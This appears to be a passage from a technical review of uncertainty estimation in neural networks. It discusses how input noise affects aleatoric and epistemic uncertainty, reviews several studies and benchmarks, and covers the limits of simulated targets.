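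The model receives only x + e, so it must give the same score to an exact 2.1 and to a 2.0 that noise has shifted to 2.1. Posterior risk doesn't solve this problem. It is zero at a reading of 2.1 because the target noise is zero, the plausible functions agree and the model predicts their average. The error comes from applying the correct function to a noisy input, which the benchmark does not cover.

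An uncertainty score can respond to noise only if the noise is detectable from the input. In a single reading, noise is detectable only if the reading falls outside the usual range. If the input contains ten independent readings of x, their scatter gives the noise's standard deviation, s, to within about 25%. Grain in a photograph and frame-to-frame jitter in a joint position are also detectable, but a constant offset in a joint position is much harder to detect.

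Which kind of uncertainty should rise depends on the training data:

- **The training inputs had the same kind of noise.** A reading then no longer determines y. If x is spread evenly over a wide range, y varies around w times the reading with a standard deviation of |w|s. A variance output can learn this, so aleatoric uncertainty should rise with the noise level. Epistemic uncertainty should stay roughly flat, because the noisy inputs are familiar.
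- **The training inputs were clean.** A visibly noisy input is unfamiliar, so epistemic uncertainty should rise. The variance output has had no chance to learn what the noise does. This fits the finding by Pace and colleagues that a predicted variance added little to dropout.

Even after training on noisy data, a model can match its uncertainty to the noise in each reading only if the reading contains some sign of how noisy it is. Suppose w = 3, and half of the training readings have noise of 0.1 and half 0.5. Without such a sign, the model can learn only the average variance, so it will output a standard deviation of 1.08 for every reading, although the correct values are 0.3 and 1.5. In an early simulation with known measurement noise, *Deeply Uncertain* (2020), three methods similarly gave the same relative uncertainty to every test point, however noisy it was.

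Ancell, Bennett and colleagues (2022), in *An out-of-distribution discriminator based on Bayesian neural network epistemic uncertainty*, tested noise that was present in the training data and noise that was not. Their network estimated the brightness of an event in a simulated image. When the training images covered all levels of background noise, aleatoric uncertainty generally rose with the noise and epistemic uncertainty stayed about constant. In a second experiment, they turned random pixels black or white, which never happened in training, and epistemic uncertainty moved further from its normal range as the damage increased. The two experiments used different kinds of noise, so a stricter test would compare networks trained with and without the same kind.

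Nevin, Ćiprijanović and Nord (2024), in *DeepUQ*, used the linear formula to check the size of aleatoric estimates. They trained separate models at three noise levels, with the noise in either the inputs or the targets. The estimates rose with the noise in every experiment, but they were close enough to the true value to meet the paper's criterion in only 7 of 12 experiments with ensembles and 2 of 12 with evidential networks. The worst results came from noisy images. The criterion allowed a larger error when a method's estimates varied more, which made it easier for erratic methods to pass.

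The two kinds of uncertainty do not always separate this clearly. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) studied models that infer a rule from examples in their input. Corrupting some of the example answers raised both. This makes sense because a wrong example makes the answer more ambiguous and also gives the model less information about the rule.

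A network can also lose the evidence that an input is unfamiliar by mapping it to nearly the same internal features as a familiar one. Spectral normalization reduces this risk by limiting how far each layer can stretch distances. In the benchmark by Wizgall and colleagues, it raised the epistemic correlation by about 0.1 for four methods that compute uncertainty from a single network's features. It did not help ensembles or dropout, which instead measure disagreement among predictions.

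Engineers who know how noisy a sensor is can give the model that information. Martin and Elster (2021), in *Errors-in-Variables for deep learning*, treat the true input as unknown, so that input noise becomes part of the uncertainty estimate. *Unified Uncertainties* (2024) passes the input's uncertainty through the network together with the input. In a network trained without input noise, this uncertainty appeared as epistemic uncertainty, which the paper calls unexpected. But epistemic uncertainty should rise when the noise was absent from training.

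### What simulation leaves out

The benchmark by Wizgall and colleagues uses real inputs, but its targets are simulated from priors the researchers chose, with independent Gaussian noise of known variance. Errors in real data may have heavy tails, come from mislabelled examples or include a bias shared by many measurements. The benchmark's tables also have at most 21 input columns, so distance from the training data is a much simpler guide to uncertainty than it is for an image with 150,000 values.

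The best method in a simulation may therefore not be the best in practice. Rankings do not transfer reliably even between real data sets. Mucsányi and colleagues found that on nine of 13 tasks, the rankings of methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had a correlation below 0.5. When images were corrupted, the failure AUROC on ImageNet stayed almost constant while accuracy fell below 25%, but on CIFAR-10 the two fell together.

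Real data can reveal part of the true uncertainty if they contain repeated measurements. Paplhám and colleagues call for data sets in which many people label the same example, because the spread of their answers estimates the aleatoric part. For input noise, the equivalent is to record the same object many times with the sensor that will be used in practice. The spread of the model's predictions then shows how much error the random noise causes, but detecting a constant bias requires a more accurate instrument.
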